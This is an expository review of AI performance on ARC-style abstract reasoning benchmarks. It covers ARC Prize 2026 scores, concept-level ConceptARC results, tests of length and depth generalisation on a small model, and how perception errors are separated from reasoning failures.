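The best AI systems now fail very few ARC puzzles of any kind. On 4 December 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released the results of its annual competition, in which programs must solve unpublished puzzles without internet access. Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, and three other teams also passed the 85% Grand Prize threshold, according to the news report *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that nobody had won that prize before. The top score a year earlier was 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

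Commercial models score higher still. These are some of the percentages that ARC Prize lists for models released in the second half of 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5 | 42.4 |

A claim that "AI can't do this operation" in an ARC puzzle needs a model name and a date. Most of the failures in this section come from systems built between 2020 and 2023, or from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run but which mostly score below the best commercial models. These failures are still worth studying because a model that solves 42% of ARC-AGI-2 fails more than half the tasks, and its failures may follow a pattern.

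### The weaknesses that ARC-AGI-2 targets

ARC Prize designed new tasks for ARC-AGI-2 around three things that AI systems did badly when it launched the benchmark in 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* describes them as follows:

- **Symbolic interpretation:** a shape stands for something beyond its own pattern. For example, a small mark in a corner might specify the colour of a larger object.
- **Compositional reasoning:** several rules apply at once or affect each other.
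- **Contextual rule application:** the same rule works differently depending on the context.

These categories are not operations like counting or reflecting. A task that requires reflection could fall under any of them, depending on whether a symbol specifies the axis, another rule interferes, or only some objects need reflecting. Accuracy in these categories would measure how well a model combines and selects rules, whatever steps the rules contain.

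ARC Prize's results table gives one percentage per model for each benchmark, without separate scores for each operation. Its *Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task, and users can filter it by author, model type and model, but not by category.

A model's total score does limit how many tasks of one kind it can have failed. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set of 120 tasks, so GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% means it solved 115 and failed five. If 40 of the tasks required symbolic interpretation, it must have solved at least 35 of them, or 87.5%, even if all five failures were among them. If only 12 tasks required it, the minimum would be seven, or 58%. ARC Prize still says on its page that "current systems" fail to give symbols a meaning. That can't be true of today's best models unless such tasks are rare.

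### The 2022 probe

Researchers began sorting ARC failures by concept when nearly every system failed most of the puzzles. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, argued that solving one puzzle about an idea, such as "top", doesn't show that a program understands it. The program should also be able to solve other puzzles that use the idea differently.

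Odouard and Mitchell tested the program that came second in a 2020 ARC competition on Kaggle. The program searched for a sequence of ready-made grid operations that would reproduce the demonstrations. They chose two original tasks that it had solved. In one, the answer was the colour of the topmost stripe, and in the other, every object had to move to a red boundary. They then wrote new tasks around the same ideas, such as extracting the topmost object, moving an object below a stripe, or extracting the stripe that reaches a boundary.

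The program had solved 19% of the competition's hidden tasks. With three guesses per task, it solved four of the 14 new tasks about top and bottom (29%) and one of the 12 about boundaries (8%). Solving one more boundary task would have doubled the boundary score. Odouard and Mitchell offered the numbers only to illustrate the method.

The samples were larger for matrix puzzles in the style of RAVEN. One neural network scored 89% on RAVEN's own test problems, but 62% on 210 handmade problems about sameness and 68% on 80 about progression. Another scored 73% on RAVEN's test problems, 49% on the sameness problems and 44% on the progression problems.

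### Sixteen concepts in ConceptARC

The ARC part of the probe grew into ConceptARC, the collection of 160 tasks on which Engdahl and colleagues later tested their small model. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) covers 16 concepts, each central to at least one original ARC task, with ten new tasks per concept. Each task has three test grids, so each concept has 30.

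Moskvichev and colleagues deliberately varied the ten tasks for each concept. In one task on sameness, the solver keeps only objects with the same shape, while in another, the solver keeps lines with the same orientation. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half otherwise. A program might solve one of these by a shortcut, but it is unlikely to find shortcuts for most of the ten. Moskvichev and colleagues also made the tasks easier than ARC's, because a test that nearly every program fails can't show which concepts a program handles better.

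The table compares 415 people tested online, the top two programs from the 2020 competition, and a text-only version of GPT-4. Each person or program had three guesses per grid. The table shows the percentage of grids solved for eight of the 16 concepts and the average over all 16.

| Concept | People | First-place program | Second-place program | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 94 | 50 | 20 | 33 |
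| Copy | 94 | 23 | 27 | 23 |
| Count | 88 | 60 | 40 | 13 |
| Extend to Boundary | 93 | 77 | 47 | 7 |
| Extract Objects | 86 | 43 | 43 | 3 |
| Order | 83 | 27 | 23 | 27 |
| Same and Different | 88 | 53 | 17 | 17 |
| Top and Bottom 2D | 95 | 60 | 57 | 23 |
| Average of all 16 | 91 | 51 | 28 | 19 |

People scored between 83% and 97% on every concept. The machines had quite different strengths, so these results don't give a single order of difficulty for AI. Extending a line to a boundary was the first-place program's best concept and GPT-4's second worst. GPT-4 matched that program on Order, although it was far behind overall.

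The second-place program is the one from the 2022 probe, so ConceptARC tests its supposed trouble with boundaries again. It solved 47% of the grids on extending something to a boundary and 30% of those on moving something to one. On the two concepts closest to "top and bottom", it solved 57% (Top and Bottom 2D) and 33% (Above and Below). It again did worse on boundaries on average, but the gap is much smaller than in 2022, and the two pairs of scores overlap. The 8% score in 2022 mostly reflected which 12 tasks Odouard and Mitchell happened to write.

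Human mistakes looked different from the programs'. In one Copy task, a person put the object in the right place but deleted the original, while the first-place program produced a grid with no recognisable copy. Both answers count as failures at copying. A few tasks also had flaws. Some allowed more than one reasonable answer, and in others a solver could solve a test grid by returning the input unchanged.

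### A generator for ConceptARC tasks

Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that a program could produce interesting, varied tasks on a concept unless it already understood the concept. In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, described a generator that produces thousands of them. People supplied the understanding by writing the parts and the rules for combining them. Each task has three parts:

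1. A layout, which sets the scene, such as a hollow yellow rectangle surrounded by single red cells.
2. A selector, which picks out what will change, such as the objects inside the rectangle.
3. An action, which changes it, such as recolouring the selected objects green.

This combination is an Inside and Outside task. Changing the selector to pick objects above a reference object makes it an Above and Below task, even though the scene and the action stay the same.

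The concept limits which parts can be combined. Mondorf and colleagues divide the 16 concepts into two groups of eight. Predicate concepts, such as Inside and Outside or Same and Different, mainly restrict the selector. Action concepts, such as Count, Copy and Order, mainly restrict what happens to the selected objects. Only the action concepts are operations in the everyday sense of changing the grid, but a solver also has to test whether one thing lies inside another.

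The generator can express all 160 original tasks. The team used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new tasks for each concept. Each of the 1,600 tasks has three demonstration pairs and ten test grids, so each concept has 1,000 test grids instead of 30.

A research assistant then checked the tasks and found that in 6.2% of them, either the rule was inconsistent or the demonstrations didn't determine it. The team corrected these. A second audit accepted 1,596 of the 1,600 tasks, and the other four were then revised. An annotator who didn't know the intended concepts also labeled each task with one of the 16 concept names or "Other". These labels matched the intended ones for 96.75% of tasks. Disagreement was most common for Complete Shape, where the annotator chose "Other" for eight of its 100 tasks.

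This check is stronger than Ingram and Merritt's because the annotator worked from the grids rather than the code that made them. However, only one person did the check, and it covered each task's main concept, not everything the task requires. For example, if a task labelled Count involves counting the objects inside a container, a failure to recognise the container lowers the Count score.

### Order, sameness and counting

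Mondorf and colleagues tested eight open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each model gave one answer per test grid, and the team averaged the results over three runs. They also trained two small networks from scratch on the demonstration pairs. One, VARC, has 18 million parameters and treats a grid as an image. The table shows the percentage of test grids solved for nine of the 16 concepts.

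| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-31B | GPT-OSS-120B | VARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 83.3 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 16.7 |
| Extend to Boundary | 80.7 | 76.9 | 69.6 | 33.0 |
| Above and Below | 73.4 | 75.3 | 57.0 | 37.1 |
| Top and Bottom 2D | 66.2 | 73.6 | 35.6 | 25.4 |
| Copy | 58.4 | 50.4 | 43.2 | 9.6 |
| Inside and Outside | 58.0 | 61.3 | 33.8 | 38.5 |
| Order | 40.3 | 28.3 | 16.1 | 0.1 |
| Same and Different | 36.3 | 44.1 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
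| Count | 33.3 | 27.5 | 16.9 | 5.3 |
| Average of all 16 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 45.4 | 17.6 |

Qwen3.5-27B solves 63.5% of all grids, but more than four fifths of those about centres and only a third of those about counting. Order, Same and Different, and Count are the three lowest-scoring concepts for seven of the eight reasoning models. The exception, Qwen3-8B, solves only 4% of all grids, which leaves little room for its scores to differ between concepts.

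The three harder concepts all require a solver to compare or keep track of several objects or cells. Order tasks often involve comparing objects by height, width or number of cells and then rearranging them. Same and Different tasks require comparisons of shape, colour or internal structure, and Counting requires keeping track of several objects or cells at once. In the easier concepts, such as Center, the answer depends mostly on where things are in the grid. Mondorf and colleagues describe this as a contrast between spatial relations and comparison, which fits most of the table. Inside and Outside fits less well, because it is a spatial relation but Qwen3.5-27B scores below its own average on it.

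The gaps between models also vary by concept, which the totals don't show. Gemma4-31B trails Qwen3.5-27B by 5.5 points overall but leads on four predicate concepts: Same and Different (by 7.8 points), Top and Bottom 2D (7.4), Inside and Outside (3.3), and Above and Below (1.9). Qwen leads on all eight action concepts. GPT-OSS-120B is nearly as good as Qwen at finding centres but scores 31 points lower on Top and Bottom 2D.

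Different reasoning limits make some comparisons between models less fair. Qwen3-32B, which is older and slightly larger than Qwen3.5-27B, solved only 10.5% of the grids. Because Qwen3-32B can handle less text at once, its reasoning was limited to 20,480 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 49,152 for Qwen3.5-27B. The evaluators forced a model to answer when it reached its limit, so part of the difference in scores may come from unfinished reasoning.

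VARC's low scores reflect a shortage of training examples at least as much as an inability to represent the rules. Training it on 24 examples of each task instead of three raised its accuracy on the same test grids from 17.6% to 77.4%. This is higher than any of the reasoning models scored, although they saw only three examples.

### The same concepts in an older set

The team also gave the reasoning models the original ConceptARC tasks, which have been public since 2023. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was 54% on the old tasks and 31% on the new ones. The drop differs greatly between concepts, as these percentages for the two best models show:

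| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B, old | Qwen3.5-27B, new | Gemma4-31B, old | Gemma4-31B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same and Different | 95.6 | 36.3 | 84.4 | 44.1 |
| Count | 91.1 | 33.3 | 92.2 | 27.5 |
| Order | 73.3 | 40.3 | 56.7 | 28.3 |
| Center | 97.8 | 83.3 | 95.6 | 80.0 |
| Complete Shape | 78.9 | 77.0 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| Average of all 16 | 86.7 | 63.5 | 79.0 | 58.0 |

The models may have scored lower on the new tasks because they had seen the old ones, or discussions of them, during training. Mondorf and colleagues suspect this because they think their new tasks are no harder than the old ones, and perhaps easier. They can't confirm it without access to the training data.

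Both models do about as well on the new Complete Shape tasks as on the old ones, but their Count scores are 58 and 65 points lower on the new tasks. Exposure to the old tasks can't fully explain this difference. Those tasks all appeared together, so a model that had trained on them should do better on the old tasks for every concept. The new tasks must also differ from the old ones in some way that affects some concepts more than others.

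The team has a possible explanation for the counting results. In the original tasks, the solver usually gives the count as a separate bar, while in the new ones it has to draw a coloured bar or stripe on top of the input grid. If there are four red squares, for example, the solver may have to colour four cells along one edge and leave everything else unchanged. A model that counts correctly but starts the bar in the wrong cell gets no credit, so a score of 33% on such tasks is a poor estimate of how often the model miscounts. This explanation doesn't apply to Same and Different, where Qwen's score falls by 59 points.

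Order is the best supported of the three weaknesses because it appears in both sets. On the older tasks, Order is the lowest-scoring concept for four of the five strongest models and the second lowest for the fifth. It was also the lowest for people in 2023, at 83%, and the second lowest for the first-place program, so Order tasks may be harder for everyone. The evidence for a general problem with counting or judging sameness is much weaker, since Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B score between 84% and 96% on the older tasks with those labels.

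The findings of 2023 quickly went out of date. GPT-4 solved 13% of the Count grids with three guesses, while Qwen3.5-27B solved 91% of the same grids with one.

### Ten test grids for each task

Each task has ten test grids, so the results show whether a model that solves one grid also solves the others. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks and all ten in 23%, so in 70% of the tasks it solved some grids and failed others.

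If the model had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of tasks (0.635 to the power of 10). The real figure is much higher, so successes cluster in particular tasks. But they cluster much less than they would if the model either grasped each rule completely or missed it completely. In that case, it would solve all ten grids in about 63% of tasks and none in the others.

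Faulty puzzles could produce the same result. To test this, the team looked for grids that no model had solved. In 69% of the tasks, at least one model solved each of the ten grids, so most of Qwen's inconsistency isn't due to impossible grids. The other 31% may include some flawed tasks, though two rounds of review suggest there are few.

The test itself contributes to the inconsistency. The models answer each grid in a separate conversation, with the three demonstrations repeated, so they have to work out the rule afresh every time. A model that scores 70% on a task might have found the right rule in seven conversations and a slightly different one in three, or found the right rule in all ten and drawn three grids incorrectly. A model that lacked the operation should fail on nearly every grid. When accuracy on a concept is 40%, it is therefore useful to know whether the model solved every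 grid in four of ten tasks or four of the ten grids in each task. The totals for Qwen suggest that it usually solves only some of a task's grids.

### Do the models group tasks by concept?

People chose the 16 concept categories, so Mondorf and colleagues also tested whether models treat tasks with the same concept as similar. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just after it processed the third demonstration. For each task, they averaged the activations over eight different sets of demonstrations to reduce the influence of any particular grid.

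The team then compared tasks in threes, such as two that recolour objects and one that removes them. The comparison succeeds for the label "recolouring" if the activations for the first recolouring task are closer to those for the second than to those for the removal task. Random activations would succeed half the time. The team did this with four kinds of labels: layout, selector, action and concept.

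In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, tasks with the same layout were closest together. By layer 39, action had become the strongest grouping:

| Label | Share of successful comparisons at layer 39 |
|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% |
| Concept | 64.5% |
| Layout | 62.5% |
| Selector | 57.7% |

To test whether this result arose only because tasks with the same action look alike, the team repeated the analysis using only comparisons in which the second and third tasks had the same type of layout and similar sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. The share for action fell only to 71.6%. Measuring similarity by the visible properties of the grids, without the model, gave 60.0%. The other three models the team examined this way showed the same shift from layout to action, and the pattern was stronger in VARC, with 86.2% for action and 70.8% for concept.

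The result suggests that some of the 16 categories may combine tasks that models handle differently. The Inside and Outside tasks include recolouring, removing and moving. Suppose a model solves 80% of the recolouring tasks and 40% of the moving tasks. With equal numbers of each, it scores 60% on Inside and Outside, although it may have no difficulty with containment. If it also scores 40% when it has to move the objects above a line, it probably has difficulty with moving objects.

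The ConceptARC-100 generator records the layout, selector and action of every task, so an analyst could group the existing answers by action, or compare tasks that share an action but have different selectors. The second approach is closer to a Q-matrix than to a single label, and it could distinguish failures to choose the right objects from failures to change them correctly.

But the way a model groups tasks doesn't show which categories best separate its successes from its failures. Selectors had the weakest grouping, and Same and Different is defined by its selector, which might seem to explain the low scores. Yet Center and Above and Below are also mainly defined by their selectors, and Qwen does well on both. There are other reasons for caution:

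- The team recorded the activations before the model had written any of its reasoning, and a reasoning model may work out much of the rule after that point.
- There are 28 types of action and only 16 concepts. Some action labels are narrow, such as removing the corner cells of an object, so tasks that share one may be more alike to begin with.
- The study shows a correlation. Mondorf and colleagues haven't tested whether changing these activations would change the answers, and they suggest this as a next step.

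It would therefore be sensible to break scores down by action as well as by concept, but there isn't yet evidence for dropping the breakdown by concept. Concept is still the right category for finding out whether a model understands containment, even if the tasks group differently in the model's activations.

### What remains unknown about the strongest models

Mondorf and colleagues left out proprietary models, partly so that others could reproduce their results. Their best model is well behind the current leaders. Even Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size, gets less than half of GPT-6.2's score on ARC-AGI-2. The 33% on Count is therefore not a reliable estimate for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

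Stronger models' high ARC scores also don't show whether they have trouble with a particular operation. Qwen3.5-27B solves 87% of the original ConceptARC grids, close to the human average of 91%, but fails two thirds of the new grids on counting. A stronger model could have a similar gap in a kind of task that is rare in ARC-AGI-2, or it could have only a handful of unrelated failures.

Systems that write programs may fail at different operations. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition, using an open model from the Qwen3.8 family. Several agents separately write and test programs that turn the demonstration inputs into their outputs, and another agent inspects and revises the results. A program with the right instruction counts 30 cells as reliably as three. The system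 might still choose the wrong things to count, but it wouldn't lose count partway through, as a model that works through the grid in text might.

Existing methods are enough to make the missing measurements. The ConceptARC-100 tasks and the evaluation code are public, and a full run requires 16,000 answers. Future models may train on the published tasks, but the generator can make new ones.

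## How does accuracy change as one operation gets longer or deeper?

A category score is still an average over easy and hard items. Suppose a model always sorts up to five bars correctly and never sorts eight correctly. Its sorting score depends on how many items of each length the benchmark contains, and doesn't show that the model's limit lies between five and eight.

To find the limit, a researcher can keep the rule fixed and increase one quantity, such as the number of bars. Generators like Hodel's can supply the grids. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a set of 461 generators that keep a task's rule while varying colours, positions, lengths and grid sizes. Ideally only that quantity would change, but this is hard to fully achieve because eight bars also take up more of the grid than three.

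### Length and depth tests on BDH-CQ

In August 2026, Engdahl and colleagues ran such tests on BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model from the AI company Pathway. BDH-CQ updates an internal memory as it reads the demonstrations, then repeatedly transforms its internal state to work on the test grid. It outputs only candidate answers, with no written reasoning, and its parameters don't change during the test.

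After training, the team generated new tasks of four kinds. Each task had three demonstrations and two test inputs, and the test inputs used greater lengths or depths than the demonstrations. The results are scored by pass@2.

| Task | In the demonstrations | In the tests | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation: extend a coloured cell to the boundary | Distance 1–3 | Distance 2–8 | 48 of 48 |
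| Copying: copy a pattern to every grey marker | 1–2 copies | 1–4 copies | 48 of 48 |
| Ordering: arrange the colours of bars from shortest to tallest | 2–4 bars | Up to 8 bars | Nearly all up to five bars, then 29 of 36 at six, 8 of 24 at seven and 1 of 24 at eight |
| Nesting: recolour only the cells inside every nested frame | Depth 1–3 | Up to depth 5 | Nearly all up to depth four, then 29 of 36 at depth five |

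BDH-CQ never failed at propagation or copying, though a model with a true accuracy of 94% would also get 48 out of 48 about one time in 20. Copy was still one of its two weakest concepts on ConceptARC, so something other than the number of copies probably makes those tasks hard for it.

Accuracy on ordering and on nesting both fell to 81% at the first length or depth where the model had real trouble, but the errors were different. At eight bars, 1 of the 24 outputs was correct, and only 3 had the right height and width. The other 21 were wrong whatever order the colours were in, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model can compare eight heights. At depth five, all 36 outputs had the right dimensions, and the wrong ones typically contained a single mistake about whether something was inside a frame. An average of more than 99.9% of cells were correct across the 36 outputs, and 29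 outputs were perfect, so the other seven had at most about 0.5% of their cells wrong on average.

### Failure to extrapolate or failure to execute

A model may fail at eight bars because it can't sort that many, or because demonstrations with two to four bars don't lead it to apply the rule to eight. To tell these apart, the team kept the test inputs identical and changed only the demonstrations. In the "short" condition, the demonstrations had a length or depth of at most three to four. In the "supported" condition, one demonstration had the same length or depth as the test. If this demonstration restores the model's accuracy, the model could execute the rule but had failed to extrapolate it.

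| Correct outputs out of 24 | Short, first attempt | Supported, first attempt | Short, two attempts | Supported, two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, eight bars | 0 | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| Nesting, depth five | 15 | 16 | 19 | 24 |

Ordering improved greatly, so part of the problem was extrapolation. But the model still failed on 11 outputs, and Engdahl and colleagues attribute this failure to a limit on execution. The supporting demonstration also contains an output for eight bars, so some of the gain may come from learning what grid size to draw.

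The team concludes that the nesting failures are largely failures to extrapolate, but that is less certain because the matching demonstration added only one correct first attempt. Most of the improvement came from second attempts, so the model produced the right grid more often but didn't rank it first. With two attempts allowed, all five outputs that changed became correct. If the extra demonstration made no difference, five changes would all go the same way about one time in 16.

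In another test, the number of markers in the grid specified how far to shift something down. BDH-CQ solved 12 of 40 tasks when that number had appeared in the demonstrations and none of 120 when it hadn't. In 40 of those 120, the number lay between two demonstrated numbers, so the model failed inside the demonstrated range as well as outside it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) found something similar in a small network trained on rules for repeating an item two to eight times. The network couldn't learn a rule with nine repetitions, and when the researchers left rules with four repetitions out of its training, it became unreliable on those too.

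### Colour mappings and combined operations

A task can also become harder because the solver has to remember more. Engdahl and colleagues used demonstrations to define which colour replaces which, then had BDH-CQ apply the replacements to new sequences. It got all 96 outputs right on its first attempt, even as the number of replacements rose from two to eight.

The team then tested whether the model could combine operations. The input was a three-by-three pattern in the top left corner of the grid. The model had to reflect it, rotate it or swap two of its colours, either in place or while moving it to a marked position. The table shows correct outputs out of 72 under pass@2.

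| Operation | Alone | Combined with moving |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 72 | – |
| Rotation | 72 | 72 |
| Reflection | 72 | 47 |
| Colour swap | 26 | 0 |

The model can do reflection and movement separately but not always together. It can combine rotation with movement, so its difficulty with reflection isn't a general inability to combine an operation with movement.

Accuracy on colour swaps differed sharply across three families of patterns, each with 24 outputs. In one family, the layout stayed the same and only the colours changed. BDH-CQ got all 24 swaps right there, but none when it also had to move the pattern. In the other two families, the layout varied and the model got only one swap right in each, so combining the two operations can't be the only reason it failed the combined task. A model that replaces eight colours perfectly in a sequence can therefore fail to swap two in a small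 square, even though a breakdown might label both tasks as recolouring.

More steps don't always make a task harder. BDH-CQ solved 38 of 40 tasks that required a chain of four operations along the grid's axes. It had more trouble choosing between rules, solving only 68 of 120 tasks in which a cue determined which of two rules applied. It solved all 40 tasks in which a marker in the corner varied but the rule stayed the same.

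### Counting along a path

Larger models also have trouble when an operation requires many steps through an image. *OrdinalBench* (Tozaki and Miyamori, 2026) tested models from 2025 on finding the Nth object along a path, with N as high as 300. Its 39,000 questions involve simple loops and mazes. Some use a stride, such as counting only every second object. The starting object counts as the first, so with a stride of two, the third object is four moves away.

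On simple two-dimensional loops, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 42.6% with a stride of one to 11.8% with a stride of two, which is about chance. The drop may not come from the extra moves alone, because a stride of two both doubles the number of moves and adds a rule about which ones to count. Comparing questions that need the same number of moves would separate these effects.

Finding the Nth object on a loop doesn't always require a long count, even when N is large. On a loop of ten objects, the 300th object is 299 moves from the start, but 290 of those moves go round the loop 29 times and end back at the start. A model that divides 299 by ten and takes the remainder only has to count nine moves.

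Mazes were harder. GPT-5 scored highest on them, at 11.0%, compared with about 2.5% for guessing. On simple loops, though, GPT-5 scored 15.6%, less than half the score of the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models' ranking therefore depends on the kind of path as well as its length.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, gave newer models tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as counting tangled loops or following a rope. In July 2026, the best of six commercial models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 items (10.6%) without tools, while people averaged 96.1%. Each of the 17 tasks had only five items, so the scores for single tasks are very rough.

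On the eight counting tasks, the models' answers fell further below the true count as the count rose. This fits the team's explanation that the models don't scan the whole image, but a model that always guessed a low number would produce the same trend.

In three tasks that involve listing what lies along a path, the models usually made a mistake within the first one or two steps, and none completed a path of six or more steps in any of 18 runs. Because the mistakes came so early, shortening a ten-step path to six would hardly help. Letting models write and run image-processing code raised the best overall result to 50.6%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. With code, Claude Fable 5 solved 10 of the 25 path-following items, while the other two systems solved 1 and 3.

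### What the shape of a curve can show

A flat curve shows that extra length doesn't matter within the tested range. BDH-CQ counted 10 to 12 objects almost as well as one to three, solving 34 of 40 tasks instead of 36, but it might still fail at 30 objects. A flat curve over a much longer range is stronger evidence of a procedure that works at any length. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), small machines trained on strings of up to five symbols reversed every test string correctly with suitable settings, including one of a million symbols. Machines trained on strings of up to three symbols scored between 50.7% and 98.2%.

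A gradual decline may mean only that each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects an error, then it completes t steps with probability p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that small gains in per-step accuracy let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693.

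One of BDH-CQ's tests fits the formula well. The team made tasks with chains of objects resting on one another:

| Objects in the chain | Measured accuracy | Predicted with p = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 87% |
| 3 | 67.5% | 66% |
| 5 | 52.5% | 50% |
| 8 | 27.5% | 33% |

With 40 tasks at each length, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The curve could decline this way without the model changing its method or reaching a fixed limit. The longer chains also contain more objects, so the results don't show how much of the decline comes from the objects' dependence on one another.

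Accuracy on the ordering task falls too steeply to be explained by a constant error rate per bar. If BDH-CQ had the same chance of handling each bar correctly, its 81% accuracy at six bars would imply 78% at seven and 75% at eight, but it scored 33% and 4%. Counting every pair of bars as a separate comparison lowers the predictions only to 74% and 67%. Something else must have changed beyond six bars, and the outputs with wrong dimensions suggest one possible cause.

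However, an abrupt fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model lacks the rule. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a plan and all the knowledge they needed to keep a running total, but accuracy on single steps still fell as the task went on. This was partly because earlier mistakes in the conversation made new ones more likely.

A model may also switch methods as an operation gets longer. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng et al., 2026) examined 30 written answers in which Gemini 3.7 Flash counted 80 or more dots. In six, the model tallied the dots row by row and got the exact number each time. In the other 24, it added up estimates for each region and got the exact total only eight times. A single accuracy figure for these images would average the results of both methods.

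You can't always tell even from a wrong grid which procedure a model used, because, as Engdahl and colleagues point out, a correct rule applied incompletely can produce the same grid as a narrower rule applied in full. For example, a model that recolours a cell inside only four of five nested frames may have the right rule but have misjudged one frame, or it may have learned that four frames are enough.

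### What a small model can tell us about large ones

Pathway describes BDH-CQ as specialised for this kind of visual reasoning, unlike the general-purpose commercial models on the ARC leaderboard, so its failure at eight bars does not show where GPT-6.2 would fail. The result does show that one model can have quite different limits on operations that look equally simple, and it suggests which tests to run on other models. Ordering is a good candidate because it was also among the weakest concepts for the much larger open-weight models that Mondorf and colleagues tested.

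One reason the limits may not carry over to BDH-CQ is that it has no written reasoning to use. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps in one turn without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the version that reasons first, completed more than 100.

Larger models still lose accuracy as tasks get longer. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models, the largest with about a trillion parameters, complete instructions for a series of simple calculations. Average accuracy fell from 63% with five steps to 20% with 95 steps, and many failures involved missing answers or skipped steps. Averaging across models can hide abrupt failures, because the combined curve slopes gently if each model fails at a different length.

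Models can differ widely in how many objects they can count accurately. Jia and colleagues measured how many dots each model could count before its accuracy fell below 80%. The limit was 3 for Grok 4.20, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and about 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, although the margins of error are wide. A test with no more than three dots would have made these models look about equally good at counting.

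## When is a low category score not a reasoning failure?

A model that miscounts dots gets the same score whether it lost count or couldn't tell the dots apart. Take a puzzle in which the solver has to count red squares and draw a bar of that length. Even a model that can count may fail it in at least four ways:

- It misreads the input, for example by seeing two touching squares as one.
- It makes a mistake in writing out the answer, such as leaving out a row of the grid.
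- The puzzle's designers draw the operation in a way that demands something extra, as in ConceptARC-100, where the solver has to place the bar correctly on top of the input.
- The harness, which is the software around the model during the test, cuts its reasoning short or deletes what it has worked out so far.

### Describing each image before reasoning

People easily solve most ARC puzzles shown as coloured pictures but find the same puzzles much harder as rows of numbers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that the puzzles favour human eyesight. They argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, do badly mainly because they misperceive the puzzles.

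To test this, the team compared two ways of giving a model a puzzle. In the usual way, the model gets all the images and answers. The alternative has two stages:

1. The model describes each image separately in words. The prompt asks for things that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes.
2. The model gets all the descriptions along with the original images, works out the rule and answers.

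In the description stage, the model sees only one image at a time, so it can't compare inputs with outputs to find the rule.

The team used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. In Bongard-LOGO, one set of drawings shares a concept that another set lacks, and the solver decides which set a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, six demonstrations show which objects make a board light up, and the solver predicts what other combinations of objects will do. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

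| Puzzles | Model | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 |

The team then read the models' written reasoning for 50 sampled tasks each from Mini-ARC and ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong: perceiving the demonstrations, inferring the rule (inductive reasoning), perceiving the test input, or applying the rule (deductive reasoning). In each cell below, the number before the arrow is for images only, and the number after it is with descriptions.

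| Earliest error | Mini-ARC | Bongard-LOGO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving demonstrations | 38 → 22 | 25 → 10 | 29 → 22 |
| Inferring the rule | 4 → 9 | 5 → 12 | 6 → 7 |
| Perceiving the test input | 1 → 2 | 7 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Applying the rule | 1 → 4 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| All errors | 44 → 37 | 38 → 27 | 38 → 32 |

On Bongard-LOGO, descriptions cut the errors from 38 to 27, and the share from misperceiving the demonstrations fell from 65.8% to 37.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that perception errors cause about 80% of failures.

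But reasoning errors rose as perception errors fell. On Bongard-LOGO there were 19 fewer perception errors and 8 more reasoning errors. This happened because each failure is assigned to its earliest error, so a misread puzzle counts as a perception error even if the model would also have got the rule wrong. On Mini-ARC, GPT-4o with descriptions perceived 26 of the 50 puzzles correctly and solved only 13 of them. Perception errors were the most common first error, but GPT-4o also reasoned poorly on the puzzles most like ARC.

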